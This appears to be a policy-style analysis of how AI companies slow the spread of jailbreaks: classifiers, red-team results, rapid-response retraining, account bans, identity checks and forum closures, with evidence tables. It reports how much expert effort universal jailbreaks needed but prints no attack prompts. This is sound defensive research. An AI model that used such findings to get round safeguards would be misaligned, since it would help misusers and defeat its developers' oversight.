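Defenders can try to slow the spread of a bypass by making it harder to find, stopping people from packaging it, interfering with its distribution, penalising its users, or shortening the time it works. Companies that run their own AI models now combine several of these measures. Shortening a jailbreak's lifetime looks the most promising, because it also takes the jailbreak away from people who already have it. Companies also rely on account bans and identity checks, but there is much less evidence that these work.

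### Making jailbreaks harder to find

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the best test results for a classifier. The system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A first check, which uses very little compute, monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation. If it detects something suspicious, as it did in about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier examines the request and the answer together.

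Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to get past the system. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got answers to all eight forbidden questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. The best jailbreak took 30 hours to find and worked on at least six of the questions.

The system also seems to inconvenience few people. Anthropic ran it in the background on real traffic for a month and found that it would have refused 0.05% of requests. The original version, from 2025, refused 0.38%.

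Despite the many hours of testing, the robustness result doesn't show that the new version is harder to break than its predecessor. Testers found five jailbreaks of similar seriousness in 569,000 attempts on the earlier version. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 1.7, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. The new version is, however, much cheaper to run.

It also matters who does the testing. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in the previous version either, but experts outside the programme did. Cunningham and colleagues report this in a footnote, adding that it took substantial effort and automated tools.

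Specialists at Britain's AI Security Institute have often needed only hours to find a jailbreak. In April 2026 they took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer hacking requests, according to OpenAI. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including those that took the model many steps. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but the institute could not check the final fix because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

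The two tests covered different subjects, so their results don't necessarily mean that OpenAI's safeguards were hundreds of times weaker than Anthropic's. Hacking is harder to police than weapons of mass destruction because attackers and defenders ask for much the same things. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on its next group of models, shows the same difficulty. The company's monitoring system caught 94.8% of a set of challenging biological cases but only 80.6% of the hacking cases.

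### Whether the effort is still rising

In December 2025, the AI Security Institute reported a 40-fold increase in the time an expert needed to bypass safeguards against biological misuse, from 10 minutes in the first test to more than seven hours in the second. But the expert in the first test only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness, while the expert in the second had to invent a method because no public one was good enough.

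The increase therefore partly measures the difference between copying an existing jailbreak and finding a new one. That difference makes the increase more relevant to unskilled users, who can repeat a 10-minute search but probably not seven hours of expert work. It also suggests that a developer can gain a lot just by blocking every jailbreak already in circulation.

Later results show no clear further rise:

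| Model | Reported | Subject | Time the institute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two unnamed models | December 2025 | Biology | 10 minutes |
| Later of the two | December 2025 | Biology | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Not specified | Hours for a single exchange, days for longer tasks |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Hacking | Often within hours |

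The Fable 5 figures are Anthropic's, as reported by CNAS, which does not say whether that jailbreak was universal. For GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, and these seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. But OpenAI had given the testers the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of its safety monitor and immediate feedback from its classifiers. Real attackers would have none of these, so they would probably need longer to find such jailbreaks.

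CNAS thinks jailbreaks became easier to find after the institute developed a new kind of attack in February 2026. That is plausible, but the change of subject from biology to hacking could also explain why the time needed to find a jailbreak stopped rising. The institute has found that progress depends heavily on the company and the subject. More capable models were hardly any harder to jailbreak, and the effort a company put into its defences seemed to matter much more.

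### Repairing a jailbreak from a few examples

If experts can break every system within hours or days, a developer might do better to expect jailbreaks and focus on removing them quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed this approach in *Rapid Response* (2024) and built a test for it. The developer watches for new jailbreaks, collects a few examples of each and retrains a filter to block that whole class of jailbreak.

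The researchers took six known kinds of jailbreak and gave the defence one successful example of each. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations of each kind, applying the same trick to different harmful requests. The researchers used these imitations and harmless requests to retrain a classifier that checks prompts before they reach the main model. They tested the method on GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models.

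After the classifier was retrained, new attacks of the kinds it had seen succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Altered versions it had not seen, prepared to imitate how people rework blocked jailbreaks, succeeded less than 1/15 as often. The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests.

When the researchers retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, counting both familiar and altered ones. With 1,000 imitations of each example, about 1.3% did. A defender can therefore produce variations of a jailbreak with as little effort as the people who share it.

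However, the researchers chose the altered versions in advance. A real jailbreaker can see which attempts fail and keep adjusting, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who understood the defence might design an attack around it. They also assume that the company can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. If it doesn't, it has no example to learn from.

Faster retraining shortens only part of a jailbreak's lifetime, because the company first has to discover the jailbreak. If discovery takes 20 days and the repair takes 10, cutting the repair to one day would reduce the lifetime from 30 days to 21. If the jailbreak is on a public forum and the company sees it within a day, the same improvement would cut the lifetime from 11 days to two. Rapid response should therefore work best against the jailbreaks that spread most openly, and worst against those that a group like Boko Haram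 teaches in private.

Peng and colleagues think the approach best suits misuse that requires long access to a model, or in which each failure does little damage. *JailbreaksOverTime* gives the approach some further support, since a classifier retrained weekly kept up with ten months of real prompts, though nobody was trying to evade that classifier.

### Rapid response in practice

AI companies have adopted much of this approach. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promised to begin deploying preliminary defences as soon as it had confirmed their severity. The classifier it had just trained to repair Fable 5 was a response of this kind.

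OpenAI also searches for jailbreaks automatically. It used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The best one it found let the model complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards. After OpenAI changed the safeguards, the model completed none of the tasks with that jailbreak. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability.

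The fall from 10% to zero applies to one attack. OpenAI also reproduced and fixed the specific jailbreaks that the AI Security Institute had reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. This is less encouraging than the laboratory result, where one example was enough to block most variants. The institute's testers are far more skilled than most people who rework a prompt on a forum, so the fixes may still stop ordinary users.

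A jailbreak that a company has blocked can also start working again when the company releases a new model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published before the release of GPT-6 Astra, describes tests to check that jailbreaks from earlier rounds remained blocked. These tests take little effort, and they matter because old prompts stay on forums and in private collections. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither figure measures how long a new jailbreak keeps working once people share it, which is what we would most like to know.

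Stronger safeguards against using models for hacking are also more inconvenient. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier safeguards, and OpenAI accepted that they would get in the way of legitimate users. A user whose prompt is blocked can retry it on a less capable model. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safety checks might interrupt long tasks that seemed unrelated to security.

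### Banning accounts

A company can also act against the person using a jailbreak. When an account crosses certain risk thresholds, OpenAI reviews it automatically and sometimes manually. The company may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, limit its access to help with hacking or biology, or ban it. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

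Unlike most other measures, bans should catch people who copy jailbreaks more easily than people who invent them. If thousands of users paste in the same prompt, the company needs to recognise only one piece of text, but someone using a new method may look like an ordinary customer.

The threat of a ban also matters more when a project takes a long time. Someone who needs a chatbot's help on 30 days, with a 5% chance of losing the account each day, has only about a 21% chance of finishing with the original account. But if new accounts are easy to get, the person needs 1.5 replacements on average. Recovering from a ban then takes a little money and time, whereas someone with a banned game console has to buy another one.

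The evidence suggests that determined users can replace banned accounts. Boko Haram's trainers helped set up accounts on several platforms, and its members switched between them. The Storm-2139 network used login credentials that Microsoft's paying customers had left exposed, so closing those accounts would have hurt the customers first. Forum sellers now offer access to Claude too, though Hughes and colleagues found that some had none to sell. This fraud shows that people want to buy accounts, but it does not show how many banned users return that way.

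OpenAI's reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 do not give the number of accounts it banned, the share of those accounts that were using jailbreaks, or the number of banned users who came back. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can estimate how much bans reduce misuse.

Bans can also block legitimate users. OpenAI calls them a "coarse tool" because security researchers may do the same things as attackers. Many people also use a model through another company's app, where one account can represent thousands of users. App makers can attach an identifier to each user's requests so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking everyone else.

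### Identity checks and restricted versions

A company can limit its model's most dangerous abilities to people it has checked. Anthropic did this by giving Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5 to the public. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets individuals verify their identity and request more help with security work, and organisations can apply for their teams. A separate programme serves life-sciences organisations. OpenAI still monitors approved users and blocks the highest-risk requests.

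Restricted access could reduce spread in two ways. A company can make the public version stricter without stopping all legitimate work, and some skilled people may no longer need a bypass. Microsoft's developer mode for the Xbox One similarly gave hobbyists a legal way to run their own software. But many early jailbreakers told Inie and colleagues that they did it out of curiosity or for fun. An approved account for analysing malicious software would not satisfy them, so restricted access will probably lead fewer people to stop looking for bypasses than developer mode did.

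Identity checks also can't help when somebody jailbreaks the public version, which is what worried the government about Fable 5 in June.

Approved accounts are also worth more to a thief or reseller. OpenAI requires individual members of its hacking programme to turn on extra account security to keep access to its most capable models for this work. That makes accounts harder to steal, but it doesn't stop an approved user from lending or selling access. Neither company has published figures on how often this happens.

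These checks require legitimate users to give up some privacy and sometimes delay their access. OpenAI planned to open the advanced security features of its Astra model to a small group of testers first and expand access later. It also restricts access in countries it considers high-risk. A capable defender who lives in one of those countries, or cannot prove a professional need, may therefore have less help than an attacker who buys a stolen account.

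### Closing a community

Measures against packagers and distributors have had mixed results. Prosecutors ended Team Xecuter's modchip business, but others copied its products. Police seizures of booter websites reduced attacks for weeks. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of Reddit's ban on r/ChatGPTJailbreak, so the closest evidence comes from Reddit's bans of hateful and abusive communities.

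*Not Everyone Feels the Same* (Fan, Jang and Lee, 2025) studied 1,798 disruptive users of 15 communities that Reddit closed in its "Great Ban" of 2020, using software to score how toxic each user's comments were before and after the ban. Users who had been especially and consistently active tended to become more toxic, while those who had concentrated on a single community were more likely to become less toxic.

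Other studies have found that bans reduce activity. Reddit closed two hateful forums in 2015. Chandrasekharan and colleagues reported in 2017 that many members then left the site, and those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech. In 2021, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues published a study of two other banned communities that moved to new websites. Both had fewer active users and newcomers after the move, though members of one became more extreme.

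The fall in newcomers is the result most likely to apply to jailbreaks, since people with only a mild interest may not look for a replacement forum. If the pattern holds, the ban reduced the jailbreaks' reach but had little effect on the few people who kept refining them. Fan and colleagues' results suggest the most committed members may even respond badly to a ban.

The comparison is weaker for people who already had a jailbreak, because they can keep using a saved prompt without the community that a member of a hateful forum needs. The Reddit studies also measured public posts, whereas harmful use of a jailbreak happens in a private conversation with a chatbot.

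### The measures compared

In the table, evidence is strong if somebody measured a clear effect and other explanations are unlikely. It is weak if it comes from a single case, lacks a useful count or leaves several plausible causes. The costs to legitimate users exclude what the company or the police spent.

| Measure | Stage affected | Observed effect | How long it lasted | Strength of evidence | Cost to legitimate users |
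|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai and Kia software update | Lifetime | 46% fewer theft claims for upgraded cars | No end recorded, but many owners never got it | Strong | Owners had to have it installed |
| Replacing the leaked Blu-ray and HD DVD key | Lifetime | Old key failed on new discs | A new key leaked before those discs reached shops | Strong | Some owners had to update their players |
| Letters demanding the key's removal | Distribution | Far more people saw the key | The key stayed online | Strong for publicity, weak for copying | Digg briefly deleted users' posts |
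| Denuvo | Finding | Saved up to about 20% of a game's revenue | Weeks or months for many games, hours for some in 2026 | Moderate | Put off some buyers |
| Prosecuting Team Xecuter | Packaging | The business closed | Copies of its chips appeared in 2021 | Moderate | None obvious |
| Console bans | Use | Users lost online services | Usually permanent for that console | Weak | Some second-hand buyers lost access |
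| Xbox One developer mode | Finding | No known piracy for most of the console's life | About ten years | Weak, because the console was also well designed | None, and hobbyists benefited |
| Apple adding features that jailbreakers wanted | Use | Few people returned to jailbreaking in 2019 | Apparently permanent | Moderate | None obvious |
| Seizing 15 booter addresses | Distribution | 32% fewer attacks | 10 weeks | Fairly strong | None obvious |
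| Adverts warning booter customers | Use | Attacks on British targets stopped growing | 7 or 8 months | Moderate | None obvious |
| Closing r/ChatGPTJailbreak | Distribution | Some members moved to Discord | Unknown | Weak | Researchers lost a public source |
| Anthropic's weapons classifier | Finding | No universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours | Unknown, though experts broke the previous version | Moderate | Refused 1 request in 2,000 |
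| Rapid response | Lifetime | Known kinds of jailbreak succeeded less than 1/240 as often | Unknown against people who adapt | Moderate in the laboratory, weak in practice | Some extra refusals |
| AI account bans | Use | No published figures from OpenAI | Until the user gets another account | Weak | Can affect security researchers |
| Identity checks and restricted versions | Finding and use | Unknown | Unknown | Weak | Less privacy, delays and exclusion of some countries |
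| Withdrawing Fable 5 | Use | Nobody could use the model or its bypass | 19 days | Strong | Every user lost access |
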